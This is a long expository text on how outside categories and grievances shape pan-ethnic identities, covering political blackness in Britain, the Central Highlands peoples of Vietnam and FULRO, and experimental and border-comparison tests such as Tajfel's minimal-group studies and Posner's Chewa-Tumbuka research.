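The migrants' children took up the name "black" in the late 1970s. In 1976 a racist attacker killed Gurdip Singh Chaggar, an 18-year-old, in Southall, a largely South Asian district of west London. Young men there thought the older Indian Workers' Association had done too little about it, so they founded the Southall Youth Movement. Similar Asian Youth Movements followed in other cities. *Black Britannia* (Knight, 2020) counts them as part of the wider Black Power movement because their members identified as black.

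In April 1979 police clashed with Southall residents who were protesting against the National Front, a far-right party, and a teacher named Blair Peach died. Local women founded Southall Black Sisters that year. According to History Workshop's *South Asian Political Blackness in 1970s Britain*, they felt that neither the Youth Movement nor the Workers' Association treated women as equals, and that white women dominated the women's movement. Most of the members were South Asian, and they called themselves black to declare a commitment to socialism, anti-racism and anticolonialism.

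The group had connections with Caribbean and African women through the Organisation of Women of African and Asian Descent. At one of that organization's study groups, in Brixton in 1981, the Southall women said unity was essential in theory but much harder in practice. In a shelter for women who had fled violent homes, residents from different backgrounds had trouble getting along "because of cultural differences". History Workshop suggests that prejudice may have been part of the reason. From about 1984 Southall Black Sisters concentrated on helping South Asian women who had suffered domestic violence. It kept its name but never built a lasting movement of women from different backgrounds.

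### Grants and seats

After riots in Brixton and other inner-city areas in 1981, Labour-run councils set up race equality units and gave more money to minority organizations. Many of these councils used "black" in their policies and job advertisements to include Asians. The Greater London Council, which the Thatcher government abolished in 1986, gave grants through its ethnic minorities committee and helped fund Southall Black Sisters. A Bengali tenants' association could see an advantage in applying for grants as a black organization even if it didn't share the activists' politics, just as Asian American agencies had found it useful to apply together.

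The name also became a basis for representation. McKenzie's *From Windrush to Thatcher* describes how self-organized black groups emerged in trade unions during the 1970s and how some gained formal status in the 1980s. In 1983 members of the Labour Party founded Black Sections, a caucus for people of African, Caribbean and Asian descent. Labour had often run such candidates in seats they had almost no chance of winning. Four politicians associated with the campaign entered Parliament in 1987. Diane Abbott, Paul Boateng and Bernie Grant were of Caribbean or African descent, and Keith Vaz came from a Goan family.

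Sivanandan thought that public money weakened black unity. In 1968 the Black People's Alliance had refused to admit organizations that took government handouts, and he blamed later urban aid programs for creating "a class of black collaborators". Grants probably rewarded groups for using the common name, but also made them compete. A council that funded an Asian center and a Caribbean center separately gave each center's leaders a reason to stress how much their needs differed. *Breaking black* (Alexander, 2017), a history of political blackness, lists official multiculturalism among the causes of the coalition's breakup, because it encouraged people to organize by ethnicity and religion.

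### Modood's objection

In 1988, the sociologist Tariq Modood began to attack the use of "black" for Asians, and he set out his case at length in *Political Blackness and British Asians* (1994). He argued that the term hid much of the hostility that Asians faced. If officials define racism by color, they will look for people who are treated badly because they aren't white. But an Asian family may also face contempt for its religion, language, clothes or marriage customs. An employer may hire a Jamaican Christian but turn away a Pakistani woman in a headscarf, and a monitoring form that counts both as "black" would not reveal the discrimination.

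Modood also objected that most people already took "black" to mean Africans and their descendants, and that the pride the word carried came largely from their history. Asians who accepted the label were therefore taking a secondary place in somebody else's identity. Some Filipino and South Asian Americans complain of a similar position among Asian Americans. Modood thought people want respect for what they value in themselves, not only sympathy for what others do to them. Many Asians valued a religion or family tradition that political blackness left out.

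Modood's most damaging claim was that most Asians didn't call themselves black. The Fourth National Survey of Ethnic Minorities, which he and colleagues carried out in the mid-1990s, supported this claim. Only a minority of its South Asian respondents said they ever thought of themselves as black. The term had already lost much of its official backing by then, so the survey can't show how many would have accepted it in 1975, but nobody has produced evidence that a majority ever did.

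Other surveys found social distance between the groups. In a 1997 poll by the Institute for Public Policy Research, 32 percent of Asians said they would "mind a lot" if a close relative married an Afro-Caribbean, compared with 13 percent of whites, according to The Spectator (1997). This is weak evidence about politics, because people who want their relatives to marry within the faith can still campaign with Afro-Caribbeans against an immigration law.

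### A political position

Defenders of the term replied that it had never been meant to describe a culture. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall wrote that "Black is not a question of pigmentation" and called it a historical, political and cultural category. Sivanandan held that racism was a matter of power, not prejudice, and that Asians and Afro-Caribbeans had faced it in the same workplaces, hospitals and ports of entry. In *RAT and the degradation of black struggle*, he argues that common problems produced "a common culture of resistance", helped by the traditions of anticolonial struggle each group brought with it. Many activists also distrusted ethnicity because colonial governments had used it to divide their subjects.

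On this view, a Punjabi who called himself black in 1970 was declaring what he would fight for and with whom, and his neighbor could decline to join him. A survey of what Asians call themselves therefore can't show that political blackness was mistaken, just as the fact that most workers aren't socialists doesn't show that socialism is mistaken about who the workers are. *Patterns of identity among ethnic minority people*, a later analysis of the Fourth National Survey, gives the defenders some support. It used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together, and found five dimensions of ethnic identity. One was being a member of a racialized group, and two others concerned how people described themselves. People could evidently feel that others treated them as a race without expressing it in the label they chose.

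This reply works for the activists but not for the councils. If "black" is a political position, only people who hold that position are black, and officials should not assign it to every Asian in the borough. *To Be (Politically) Black and British*, an article published by the African American Intellectual History Society, distinguishes the coalitions of the 1970s and 1980s from what Modood criticized, which was political blackness as a "hegemony", the standard way to talk about all minorities. Outsiders usually impose a label and insiders then take it over. Here the sequence went a step further and partly reversed, as a name people had chosen for themselves became a category that others put them in.

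Some of the term's own theorists acknowledged divisions among the people it covered. In the late 1980s Paul Gilroy, a sociologist who wanted to keep an inclusive "black", acknowledged that Britain's black communities were "economically stratified and politically split", especially between Afro-Caribbeans and Asians. Hall wrote in 2000 that a single political category could no longer contain these communities. Alexander is sympathetic to the old coalition but thinks its defenders were too reluctant to examine these differences, and so left the study of Asian identity to people who treated Asian culture as fixed and separate. She also encountered the split when she began fieldwork among young black Londoners in the late 1980s, one of whom told her, laughing, that "Blacks and Asians don't get on".

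### How the coalition came apart

In December 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the race relations laws, stopped recommending that employers and public bodies classify Asians as black. The decision removed much of the official reason to use "black" in its political sense, though people could still do so. Employers and councils increasingly wrote "black and Asian" or "black and minority ethnic" instead.

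The economic positions of the groups were also diverging. The Independent, citing the Fourth National Survey, reported that more than 80 percent of Pakistanis and Bangladeshis lived in households with incomes below half the national average. African Asians, mostly people of Indian descent who had come from East Africa, were more likely than whites to earn over £500 a week. Alexander points out that what people called an "Asian" advantage belonged to Indians and East African Asians. The widest gap was within the Asian population, so neither "black" nor "Asian" described a common economic position very well.

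The dispute over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* then divided people who had marched together, and calling everyone black gave them no way to settle it. Many Muslims considered the book an insult to the Prophet Muhammad. Protesters burned a copy in Bradford in January 1989, and the following month Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, called for Rushdie's death. Rushdie, who was born in India to a Muslim family, had written against British racism. Much of the secular left defended him, and members of Southall Black Sisters helped found Women Against Fundamentalism, which demonstrated against the protesters.

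British law gave Muslims little protection. The blasphemy law protected only Christianity. The Race Relations Act covered Sikhs and Jews, whom the courts treated as ethnic groups, but not Muslims, who came from many different ethnic groups. *Political mobilisation by minorities in Britain* reports that Muslims organized separately and mostly demanded that the state extend the principle of racial equality to them, although they weren't a racial group. They were asking, as Muslims, for the protection that black activists had won.

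According to the same article, religious feeling alone probably doesn't explain this. Hindus and Sikhs mobilized relatively little, and they were much better off than Pakistani and Bangladeshi Muslims, who shared poverty as well as a faith. That fits the structural explanation of pan-ethnic identity. The label "Muslim" also covers people of different national origins, and for many it has become more important than ethnicity. In Opinium's *Multicultural Britain in the 21st Century* (2016), 47 percent of Muslims said their faith was the most important part of their identity, while 43 percent of Black Britons named ethnicity as the key to describing themselves.

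The 1991 census was the first in Britain to ask people to classify themselves ethnically, as The Independent's *How many black men have white partners?* notes. The form offered "White", three "Black" boxes (Caribbean, African and Other), "Indian", "Pakistani", "Bangladeshi", "Chinese" and a box for any other group. An Indian who considered himself politically black could say so only by writing it in, and his answer would be counted apart from those of other Indians. The Commission had changed its advice more than two years earlier, so the census can't have started the decline, but it made the change hard to undo. To check whether it hires enough local Asians, a council has to compare its staff with the census, so it must use the same boxes.

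For the 2001 census, officials put the South Asian groups under the heading "Asian or Asian British", added mixed categories, and asked about religion in a separate question. In 2011 they added "Arab" and "Gypsy or Irish Traveller". Neither revision restored a common category for Asians and people of African descent.

The older meaning of "black" survives in some places. According to History Workshop, many trade unions still use it for all racialized members. In 2017 Iyiola Solanke, a law professor at Leeds, started a Black Female Professors Forum and deliberately included South Asian women. Alexander, who was involved, writes that the worries about including South Asian women came most often from those women themselves. Modood had complained that "black" took something away from Asians, whereas these women feared taking something from black colleagues, whose position in universities was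 worse than theirs. An academic of African descent also warned that some people would object to the definition. "Black" is now so widely understood to mean African descent that even people who agree with the older usage have to explain it.

### BAME

The administrative terms "BME" (black and minority ethnic) and "BAME" (black, Asian and minority ethnic) cover much the same people as political blackness did, but BAME never had a movement behind it. Public bodies and employers used it to count staff, patients and pupils, who didn't need to identify with the term to be counted. *Race and opportunity in Britain* (2021), a report by the think tank British Future, says that "almost nobody" thinks of their identity in those terms.

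People who don't identify with the acronym can still tolerate it. Number Cruncher Politics' *British Future Race Relations Polling* (2021), conducted for the think tank British Future, surveyed 2,000 ethnic minority adults online in January and February 2021. British Future reports that six in ten found "Black, Asian and Minority Ethnic" acceptable and one in six found it unacceptable. "Ethnic minority" was slightly more popular, with 68 percent supporting or accepting it and 13 percent opposed. The question was about which terms officials should use, so it provides very little evidence about solidarity.

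People are more critical of "BAME" when asked about its effects. YouGov found that 45 percent of ethnic minority Britons thought people used the term to oversimplify minority views and experiences, while 24 percent thought it improved understanding. Mixed-race Britons, at 60 percent, and Indians, at 52 percent, were the most likely to hold the first view. The NHS Race and Health Observatory, which studies ethnic inequalities in health care, received more than 5,000 responses when it asked the public about collective terms, but no umbrella term won a majority, according to *Survey finds ‘BAME’, ‘BME’ and ‘Ethnic Minority’ not representative*.

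Critics of BAME mostly object that averages hide differences between the groups it combines. For example, a hospital trust with many Indian consultants can report excellent BAME figures even if it has no black managers. Native Hawaiians made a similar objection when American officials counted them with Asians. Policy Exchange's *A portrait of modern Britain* criticizes the media for treating minorities as a single political entity, although there is no single "BME community" and London's schoolchildren speak over 100 languages.

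In March 2021 the Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities, which the government set up after the previous summer's Black Lives Matter protests, recommended that officials stop using the term BAME and refer to specific groups where possible. Many campaigners rejected the report because they thought it played down institutional racism, but the advice on BAME was among its less controversial proposals. The government accepted that advice and now uses "ethnic minorities" as its collective term for everyone except the white British majority. This includes white minorities such as Roma and Irish Travellers, whom the activists of 1968 did not call black.

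## The highland peoples of Vietnam

Vietnam's Central Highlands lie between the coastal plain and the borders with Laos and Cambodia. In 1954 about a million people from some twenty indigenous peoples lived there, according to *Vietnam's Ethnic Minorities at War* (2024) by the anthropologist Oscar Salemink. Few ethnic Vietnamese had settled among them. Lowland Vietnamese called all these peoples *moi*, which means "savages". French colonial officials used the same word until the 1930s, when they began to replace it with *montagnards*, or "mountain dwellers".

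Four of the largest peoples were the Bahnar, Jarai, Rhade and Koho. The Jarai and Rhade speak related Austronesian languages, from the same family as Malay. The Bahnar and Koho speak Austroasiatic languages, from the same family as Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. The American anthropologist Gerald Hickey wrote *The Major Ethnic Groups of the South Vietnamese Highlands* (1964) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He notes that neighbors usually knew enough of each other's languages to talk. He also found that the larger groups had a good deal in common. They all grew rice on plots they cut and burned out of the forest, and called their spirits *yang*.

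None of them had a lasting political organization larger than the village. Villages fought one another and sealed alliances with blood oaths. According to an eighteenth-century account that Hickey cites, the Jarai raided the Bahnar for slaves and sold them to the Lao. Some leaders united several groups for a while. In 1888 a European adventurer named Mayrena proclaimed himself "Marie I, King of the Sedang" and won a following among several peoples. His full beard and physical feats had convinced a Sedang chief that he had unusual spiritual force. Mayrena's kingdom ended the next year, when he went to Belgium and the French refused to let him back.

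### A race, a territory and a junior high school

French officials turned loosely connected villages into "tribes", then grouped the tribes under a single ethnic label and tied them to a territory. Salemink calls these processes tribalization, ethnicization and territorialization in *The French Indochina War in the Central Highlands* (2024). Tribalization came largely from routine government work, as officials classified villages by language, devised scripts and wrote down customary law. Léopold Sabatier, who administered Darlac province from 1911 to 1926, founded schools for the Rhade and tried to keep Vietnamese settlers and French plantations off their land. He lost his post after a land rush in 1925, when planters and companies bid for 92,000 hectares within a few months.

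In the late 1930s a religious movement spread across the tribal boundaries the French had drawn. It began with a rumor that a man and a python had had a child, the incarnation of the thunder spirit's son. Hickey describes pilgrims who brought offerings to the father's house and went home with small bottles of "magic" water. Many Jarai stopped farming because they expected a golden age, and the Sedang attacked French outposts. In July 1938 Governor-General Jules Brévié decided that the highlanders, for all their differences, formed one "racial group" distinct from every other in Indochina. The French also had military reasons to promote a common identity, since they wanted highland soldiers and allies against Vietnamese nationalists.

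In May 1946, while negotiating with Ho Chi Minh, the communist leader who had declared Vietnam independent, France detached five highland provinces from Vietnam to form a territory called the *Pays Montagnard du Sud-Indochinois*, the highlander country of southern Indochina. Salemink notes that its borders followed those of the state France was trying to break up rather than the areas where highlanders lived. They left out many highlanders, including several groups that had resisted French rule. A delegation that the French had assembled then asked France to protect "all the individuals wearing loincloths". After 1949 the French made the territory a crown domain of the former emperor Bao Dai, whom they had brought back as Vietnam's head of state. His 1951 edict guaranteed the highlanders' customs and land rights.

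Schools brought the future leaders together, as boarding schools had done for American Indians. The Montagnard Foundation's *Human Rights Violations* (1993), which highland exiles submitted to a United Nations workshop, complains that the whole region had only one junior high school, the Collège Sabatier in Ban Me Thuot. Its graduates became clerks, nurses and teachers, and rarely rose further. But because they shared one school, the few highlanders who got that far met pupils from other peoples. Human Rights Watch's *A History of Resistance to Central Government Control* (2002) describes the schooling of two leaders, drawing on Hickey's *Free in the Forest* (1982), the most detailed history of the highland movement. Y Bham Enuol, a Rhade born in 1913, attended a Franco-Rhade school, a missionary Bible school and the national school of agriculture, and then worked as a civil servant in two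 provinces. Y Thih Eban, a younger Rhade, attended the Franco-Jarai school in Pleiku and then the Collège Sabatier.

Highlanders from different groups also met in the army. By the Foundation's count, the French raised thirteen highland battalions, only one of which had a highland commander. From 1953 they gave the soldiers a propaganda journal, *Le Petit Montagnard*, with editions in four languages.

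This attention didn't make highlanders loyal to France. The French forced men to work on plantations and pressed village headmen to supply recruits. Several educated young Jarai and Rhade joined the Viet Minh, Ho's nationalist movement, which promised to respect minority languages and cultures. In 1946, the French had highland chiefs swear an oath of loyalty. A few days later, the Viet Minh held its own ceremony in the same area, and many of the same people took part.

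### From Diem's settlers to BAJARAKA

The Geneva agreements of 1954 divided Vietnam, and the highlands went to the South. Ngo Dinh Diem, who founded the Republic of Vietnam in the South in 1955, wanted to make the highlanders Vietnamese. He abolished the crown domain and ended the highlanders' land rights, customary courts and teaching in their own languages. He also banned highland dress in towns and the possession of spears and crossbows, which the highlanders needed for hunting.

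Diem moved Vietnamese settlers onto highland land, many of them Catholic refugees from the communist North. Salemink writes of hundreds of thousands of refugees. The Montagnard Foundation claims a million settlers, but also reports that the government's land development program had brought 75,000 Vietnamese to about 15,000 hectares by July 1959. From 1957 the same program gathered highlanders into larger villages, where officials encouraged or forced them to give up shifting cultivation for permanent fields. According to the Foundation, a 1959 decree let highlanders keep what they grew but not own the land. The historian Stan Tan has defended Diem's farm policies as more respectful of highland culture than this account suggests. Salemink replies that Tan ignores eyewitness reports of how officials carried out the policies.

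In 1955 a group of French-trained highland civil servants and intellectuals formed a Highlander Liberation Front. In 1958 they renamed it BAJARAKA, from the first syllables, loosely spelled, of Bahnar, Jarai, Rhade and Koho. These four peoples made up most of the population in the four highland provinces. The name listed each people separately, unlike *moi* or *montagnard*, but it left out the Mnong, Sedang and other sizable groups. The Rhade, who had the most schooling, dominated the leadership.

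BAJARAKA held demonstrations in the provincial capitals that year to demand the autonomy the highlands had before 1955. On September 15 the government jailed Y Bham Enuol and six other leaders, including Y Thih Eban, the Bahnar Paul Nur and the Jarai Nay Luett. Y Bih Aleo, a prominent Rhade, escaped arrest and joined the communist underground. He later became vice chairman of the National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement against the southern government, and led its organization for highland autonomy.

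### The revolt of 1964

In 1961 the CIA began to arm and train Rhade villagers to defend their homes against the National Liberation Front, and within a year the program had spread to dozens of villages. Diem suspected that armed highlanders under American command meant a return to French divide-and-rule, so he ordered the village defenders disarmed. The US Army then took over the program and sent highland fighters to distant border camps, where they served under Vietnamese officers who often despised them. Salemink reports that the force shrank from 38,500 men in January 1963 to 19,000 a year later, mostly through desertion.

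After a coup killed Diem in November 1963, the new government released Y Bham Enuol and made him a deputy province chief. But some of his colleagues had already crossed into Cambodia, where they met activists from two other minorities with grievances against Vietnam. The Cham once had a kingdom on the central coast, which the Vietnamese conquered over several centuries. The Khmer Krom are ethnic Khmers of the Mekong Delta, and some of them wanted the delta to rejoin Cambodia. The three movements formed a coalition called the United Front for the Liberation of Oppressed Races, known by its French acronym, FULRO.

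On September 20, 1964, highland soldiers in five camps rose against their Vietnamese commanders, killed some of them, and took other Vietnamese and American soldiers hostage. Human Rights Watch puts the number of rebels at 3,000. In leaflets, they accused "expansionist Vietnamese" of genocide, and they demanded the special status that the highlands had enjoyed under Bao Dai, with an army and flag of their own. American officers talked most of them into freeing their hostages. A group of the rebels took Y Bham Enuol from his house to Cambodia, where about 2,000 followers joined him. The Americans also brought in Hickey, who told HistoryNet that Y Bham Enuol, Paul Nur and Nay Luett had been his friends since his earlier research. He therefore wrote his history of the movement with unusually close knowledge, and probably with some sympathy.

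### An alliance in search of a common race

The allies all opposed the Vietnamese but had conflicting claims to the highlands. Les Kosem, a Cham major in the Cambodian army, was the strongest figure behind FULRO. He promoted the idea that the highlands were "upper Champa", part of the old Cham kingdom, while the highlanders claimed the same land under its French name. The exiles' 1993 account says that the Cham had driven the highlanders' ancestors off the coast and into the mountains.

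In February 1965 Prince Norodom Sihanouk, Cambodia's head of state, held a conference in Phnom Penh to present FULRO to the world. Participants heard that highlanders, Cham and Khmer all belonged to one "Austrien" race. Salemink attributes the idea to Charles Meyer, Sihanouk's French adviser, though Meyer later attributed it to the Cambodian general Lon Nol. The term merged the names of the Austronesian and Austroasiatic language families, which linguists had treated as separate, and the proposed race left out the Vietnamese. Some FULRO documents therefore referred to the oppressed "race" in the singular. The theory would have supported Sihanouk's claims to parts of South Vietnam, so he, like the French in 1938, had political reasons for wanting these peoples to be one race.

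### Rival offers

Every power in the war offered the highlanders something. Hanoi made broadcasts in highland languages promising autonomy, and took highland leaders to see the autonomous zones it had set up for minorities in the North. Nguyen Cao Ky's government, which took power in Saigon in 1965, appointed Paul Nur to the cabinet and approved a law that let highlanders own land. Six highlanders, one of them from FULRO, won seats in the National Assembly. The Americans offered pay and weapons, and Cambodia offered a refuge.

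These offers split the movement. Nay Luett eventually also became a minister in Saigon, while Y Bih Aleo stayed with the communists. Armed bands joined and left the South Vietnamese forces, and nearly all of them claimed to act for Y Bham Enuol, who was across the border and losing touch with them. In late 1968 the Cambodian authorities put him under house arrest in Phnom Penh. Much of the rest of FULRO in Vietnam switched to the Saigon government's side in 1969.

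The government went on taking land, and in 1973 a Jarai leader named Kpa Koi gathered some of the old units around Ban Me Thuot and opened talks with the communists. In March 1975 his men and the Rhade villages nearby kept quiet as North Vietnamese tanks approached the town. The surprise attack started the collapse of South Vietnam, which fell the next month. According to Asia Times, about 150 FULRO soldiers sought refuge in the French embassy in Phnom Penh after the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communists, took the city. The Khmer Rouge forced them out and executed Y Bham Enuol.

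The new government in Hanoi didn't grant autonomy either. It sent more settlers to the highlands, and Kpa Koi and others went back to guerrilla war. The last 400 or so fighters turned up in the Cambodian jungle in 1992 with their families, short of food and ammunition. They had asked United Nations peacekeepers for weapons to fight the Vietnamese. When they asked for help reaching Y Bham Enuol, they learned he had been dead for seventeen years. They surrendered, and the United States resettled them in North Carolina.

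### Dega and Montagnard

Some highlanders had already reached the United States as refugees in the 1980s, and in 1987 they founded the Montagnard Dega Association. According to Charlie Company, a veterans' website, the founders took "Dega" from the Rhade language because most of the first refugees were Rhade and the resistance fighters had used it as their common language. They also kept "Montagnard", a word that Americans who had served in the war were likely to recognize. Highlanders had come to use the French term for themselves, and for them it had lost much of its colonial meaning.

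"Dega" has a more political meaning. Human Rights Watch found in 2002 that many politically active highlanders used it for their people, their form of evangelical Christianity, and the independent homeland they wanted. Vietnamese officials used it as another word for rebels. Not all refugees identify with the name. The Montagnard Foundation describes the Dega as a single people of Malayo-Polynesian (Austronesian) descent. This fits the languages of the Rhade and Jarai but not those of the Bahnar and Koho, whom the Foundation also counts as Dega.

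### Classification or repression

Salemink's *The Ethnography of Vietnam's Central Highlanders* (2003) argues that outsiders helped form or change the highlanders' ethnic identities by describing and classifying them. BAJARAKA and FULRO are strong evidence for this. Their leaders had attended French schools and worked for the French. In 1958 and 1964 they asked for the return of a status that France had invented, in provinces that France had grouped together. One of the organizations in FULRO kept the French name of the territory.

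The other reading is that land loss and repression united the highlanders, and the French category only supplied a name. This resembles the reactive identity that some sociologists see among Latinos. The timing supports this reading. The French declared the highlanders one race in 1938 and gave them a territory in 1946, yet highlanders fought on both sides until 1954. Their first joint political organization appeared in 1955, when Diem began to take away their land and courts. The python movement had also spread across tribes before Brévié's decision, so it didn't need an official category.

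The Hrê, a people in the mountains of Quang Ngai province, provide a rough test of whether grievances like those of the Rhade were enough to produce a demand for autonomy for all highlanders. The Viet Minh held most of the Hrê area during the war with France, and French schools and officials had little influence there after 1945. Around 1950 Viet Minh cadres demanded food and labor from the Hrê and settled thousands of Vietnamese among them. The Hrê killed hundreds of these Vietnamese, and a French agent named his Hrê fighters the "Hrê independence movement". In 1959 and 1960 the Hrê rebelled again, this time against Diem and alongside the neighboring Cor. The Hrê had much the same grievances as the Rhade, but neither revolt seems to have demanded autonomy for highlanders in general. The communists soon recruited the rebels from the second revolt.

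Land loss could apparently start a revolt without creating a wider identity. The French probably gave highlanders more than a shared name, because the schools, offices and battalions they set up for highlanders determined which of them knew each other well enough to organize. But without Diem, those clerks and sergeants might have had little reason to rebel. The two causes also overlapped, because Diem applied the same bans and resettlement programs to every highland group. A Koho and a Rhade could lose their land under the same policy because officials in Saigon had classed them together.

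Most of this evidence is about leaders and soldiers, so we can learn little from it about how far ordinary villagers shared their identity. During fieldwork in the highlands in 1991, Salemink met elderly Jarai men who had fought in the American-trained units. They considered themselves former American soldiers because the United States had paid them.

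## Tests of whether a category causes an identity

We can't tell from histories alone whether a category causes an identity, because the peoples whom outsiders grouped together usually also shared a grievance, a place or a language. For example, we can't observe how Diem's land policy would have affected Vietnam's highlands in the 1950s without the French category. Even with statistics on job segregation among Asian Americans, Okamoto could only partly separate such causes.

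A cleaner test compares people who differ in their category but in little else. Experimenters can create such a difference by assigning labels or messages at random, and a border that divides an ethnic group sometimes creates one by accident. Experiments have better controls, but a newly assigned label has no history behind it, and experimenters can't reproduce a lifetime of job discrimination.

### Dots and paintings

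Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, tested whether people would favor their own group without self-interest or earlier hostility. Their subjects were schoolboys of 14 and 15 in Bristol who already knew each other. In one experiment the boys estimated the number of dots on a screen. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", supposedly based on his guesses, but Hornsey (2008) explains in a review of this research that the criteria were meaningless. In another experiment the boys said whether they preferred a set of paintings by Paul Klee or one by Wassily Kandinsky. Banyard and Grayson, in *Experiments in intergroup discrimination (Tajfel 1970)*, note that the experimenters again assigned the groups at random.

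Each boy then went into a cubicle and divided money between two other boys, never himself. He knew only their code numbers and which group each was in. A booklet listed sets of paired payments, in points worth a tenth of a penny each, and he chose one pair from each set. One set began with 7 points for a boy in his own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, passed through 13 points each, and ended with 19 for his own group and 25 for the other. The last pair pays the most both in total and to the boy in his own group, but it gives the other boy six points more. Somebody who chooses 12 and 11 instead gives the boy in his own group seven fewer points to keep him one point ahead.

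In the dot experiment, boys dividing money between two members of the same group mostly split it about evenly, while those dividing it between members of different groups favored their own. In the painting experiment, the boys made little effort to maximize the total paid to both groups. They tried to get more for their own group, but the clearest influence on their choices was the wish to widen the gap between the groups, even when this cost their own group money.

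In earlier studies of group conflict, the groups had something to fight over. In the 1950s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran summer camps where teams of boys competed for prizes that only one team could win. Tajfel and Turner (1979) argue that such a conflict is often enough to make people act as group members, but isn't necessary.

The boys might still have assumed that others who liked Klee resembled them in other ways. In a 1973 follow-up, Michael Billig and Tajfel told some boys openly that a coin toss had decided their groups, and these boys still favored their own. Boys who were told that another boy shared their taste in paintings, but nothing about groups, favored him less. The label seems to have mattered more than any similarity it implied. Researchers have since tried this simple design on language models, also giving them arbitrary labels.

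### Favors in return

The main objection is that the boys may have expected favors to be returned. Each boy's own payment depended on what the others gave him, so an overestimator may have favored other overestimators because he assumed they would do the same for him. He couldn't reward any particular boy for being generous to him, but people often help members of their group because they believe some other member will help them.

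Experimenters can test whether a category causes an identity by changing where subjects' money comes from. In 1989, Jacob Rabbie and colleagues told some subjects that their payment would come only from the other group, and those subjects gave more to the other group. In a 1993 experiment by David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, subjects who knew they would receive a fixed sum from the experimenter, whatever anyone else did, did not favor their own group.

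The wider evidence is less one-sided. In 2014 Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of many experiments on cooperation within and between groups. Favoritism was 0.42 standard deviations where people's payments depended on one another and 0.19 where they didn't. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Expected favors therefore seem to explain more than half of the larger effect. The bare label doesn't explain all of the rest, because some of the experiments used groups with histories, such as nationalities.

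Even if the objection is right, the boys needed the label to know whom to expect favors from. A shared category could likewise lead strangers with nothing else in common to expect favors from each other. But favoring overestimators doesn't mean identifying with them. The experiments measured how boys divided small sums on one occasion, which is not evidence that any of them still cared about being an overestimator a week later.

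### A border between neighbors

In 1891 the British South Africa Company drew a boundary along a line of low hills in southern Africa. It became the border between Zambia and Malawi, and it runs through the lands of two peoples, the Chewa and the Tumbuka. The political scientist Daniel Posner saw that he could compare how the two peoples got along under different governments. *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (Posner 2004) describes how he and his assistants interviewed 180 people in four villages in July and August 2001. They chose a Chewa village and a Tumbuka village on each side of the border, with the two villages of each people less than 15 kilometers apart. The villagers grew the same crops, and all four villages were about eight kilometers from a paved road. Some people regularly visited relatives across the border.

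Villagers on both sides of the Zambia-Malawi border described the same differences between Chewas and Tumbukas. The two peoples have different languages and dances, and a Tumbuka bride's parents ask for seven cows, while a Chewa bride's parents ask for a chicken. Among people who mentioned any differences, Zambians named 1.66 on average and Malawians 1.70. But how the two groups felt about each other differed greatly between the countries.

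| | Zambia | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Think their neighbors would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other people | 21% | 61% |
| Would not vote for such a candidate themselves | 24% | 45% |
| Would not marry someone from the other people | 24% | 55% |
| Say that people in their village frown on such marriages | 6% | 38% |

The number of differences a person named had no clear effect on any of these answers. In Zambia, the most common reply to the question about differences was that none mattered, because "We are one".

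Posner attributes the contrast to the size of each people relative to the country. In both countries the national government controls jobs, roads, clinics and credit, so politicians need a following large enough to win the presidency or to bargain with whoever holds it. Chewas make up 7 percent of Zambia's population and Tumbukas 4 percent, so a politician who appealed to both could reach at most 11 percent of the country. A politician who appeals to "Easterners", a category that includes both peoples and other speakers of related languages, can reach just over 20 percent. Attacking the Tumbukas would put about a fifth of that coalition at risk.

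In Malawi, Chewas are 28 percent of the population and Tumbukas 12 percent. Chewas alone are a larger share of Malawi's population than all Easterners are of Zambia's, so a politician can build a national following among them without Tumbuka support. Hastings Banda, a Chewa who ruled Malawi from 1964 to 1994, did this. He promoted the Chewa language and told people in other regions that they were really Chewa, until Chewas made up more than half the population in official figures. Tumbukas were too few to win the presidency alone but numerous enough to support their own party. None of the other peoples in the north and center whom politicians might have mobilized made up even 5 percent of the population.

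Election results fit this arithmetic. In Zambia's 1991 election, President Kenneth Kaunda appealed to Easterners. He won 75 percent of the vote in two mainly Chewa districts and 81 percent in two mainly Tumbuka ones, compared with 16 percent outside the province. In Malawi's 1994 election, Chewas overwhelmingly supported Banda's party, and Tumbukas overwhelmingly supported one led by a Tumbuka.

But population shares don't require Chewas and Tumbukas to be rivals in Malawi. Together they make up 40 percent of the population, which is a better base than 28 percent. Their parties saw this and ran a joint candidate for president in 1999, although their voters still supported separate parties for parliament. Population shares explain why a Malawian politician can do without the other group and a Zambian one can't, but not why the division should be so bitter.

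Thirty years of Banda's rule may explain the rest of the difference. He steered development projects to Chewas and discriminated against Tumbukas in particular, whereas Kaunda emphasized national unity. Posner replies that this contrast explains how heavily each president exploited ethnic divisions, while population shares explain which division he chose. The distinction is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it. Interviews with 180 people are enough to show that attitudes differ across the border, but Posner has only two countries with which to explain why, and they differ in both their presidents and their population shares.

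Several other explanations fit the evidence poorly. Malawi and Zambia were both British colonies with the same voting rules. Missionaries gave Tumbukas much better schooling than Chewas, which caused resentment in Malawi when the government hired clerks and teachers, but the gap in schooling was about as large in Zambia. Zambia was months away from an election in 2001, which should have sharpened its ethnic divisions.

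Coalition-building is a weaker explanation of whom people will marry. Posner suggests that political hostility may spread into private life over time, or that people sort others into a manageable number of groups and so use bigger groups in a bigger country. During the colonial period, people in the copper mines called both Chewa and Tumbuka migrants "Nyasas", after Nyasaland (colonial Malawi), though some came from the Zambian side. In a 1996 survey of 71 Chewas and Tumbukas in eastern Zambia, 92 percent trusted people from their own tribe and 87 percent trusted fellow Easterners, but only 61 percent trusted other Zambians. This is evidence of solidarity among Easterners, though respondents weren't asked whether they felt like Easterners.

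### People of color

"People of color" is broader than any pan-ethnic label discussed so far, since it includes Black Americans, Asian Americans, Latinos and others who aren't white. The political psychologist Efrén Pérez has spent several years testing what makes people in these groups support one another. *(Mis)Calculations, Psychological Mechanisms, and the Future Politics of People of Color* (Pérez, 2021), an essay on his early work, draws on 25 interviews and on polls and experiments with more than 13,000 people. Those who identified more strongly as people of color supported Black Lives Matter more strongly, and the difference was about as large among Asian Americans and Latinos as among Black Americans.

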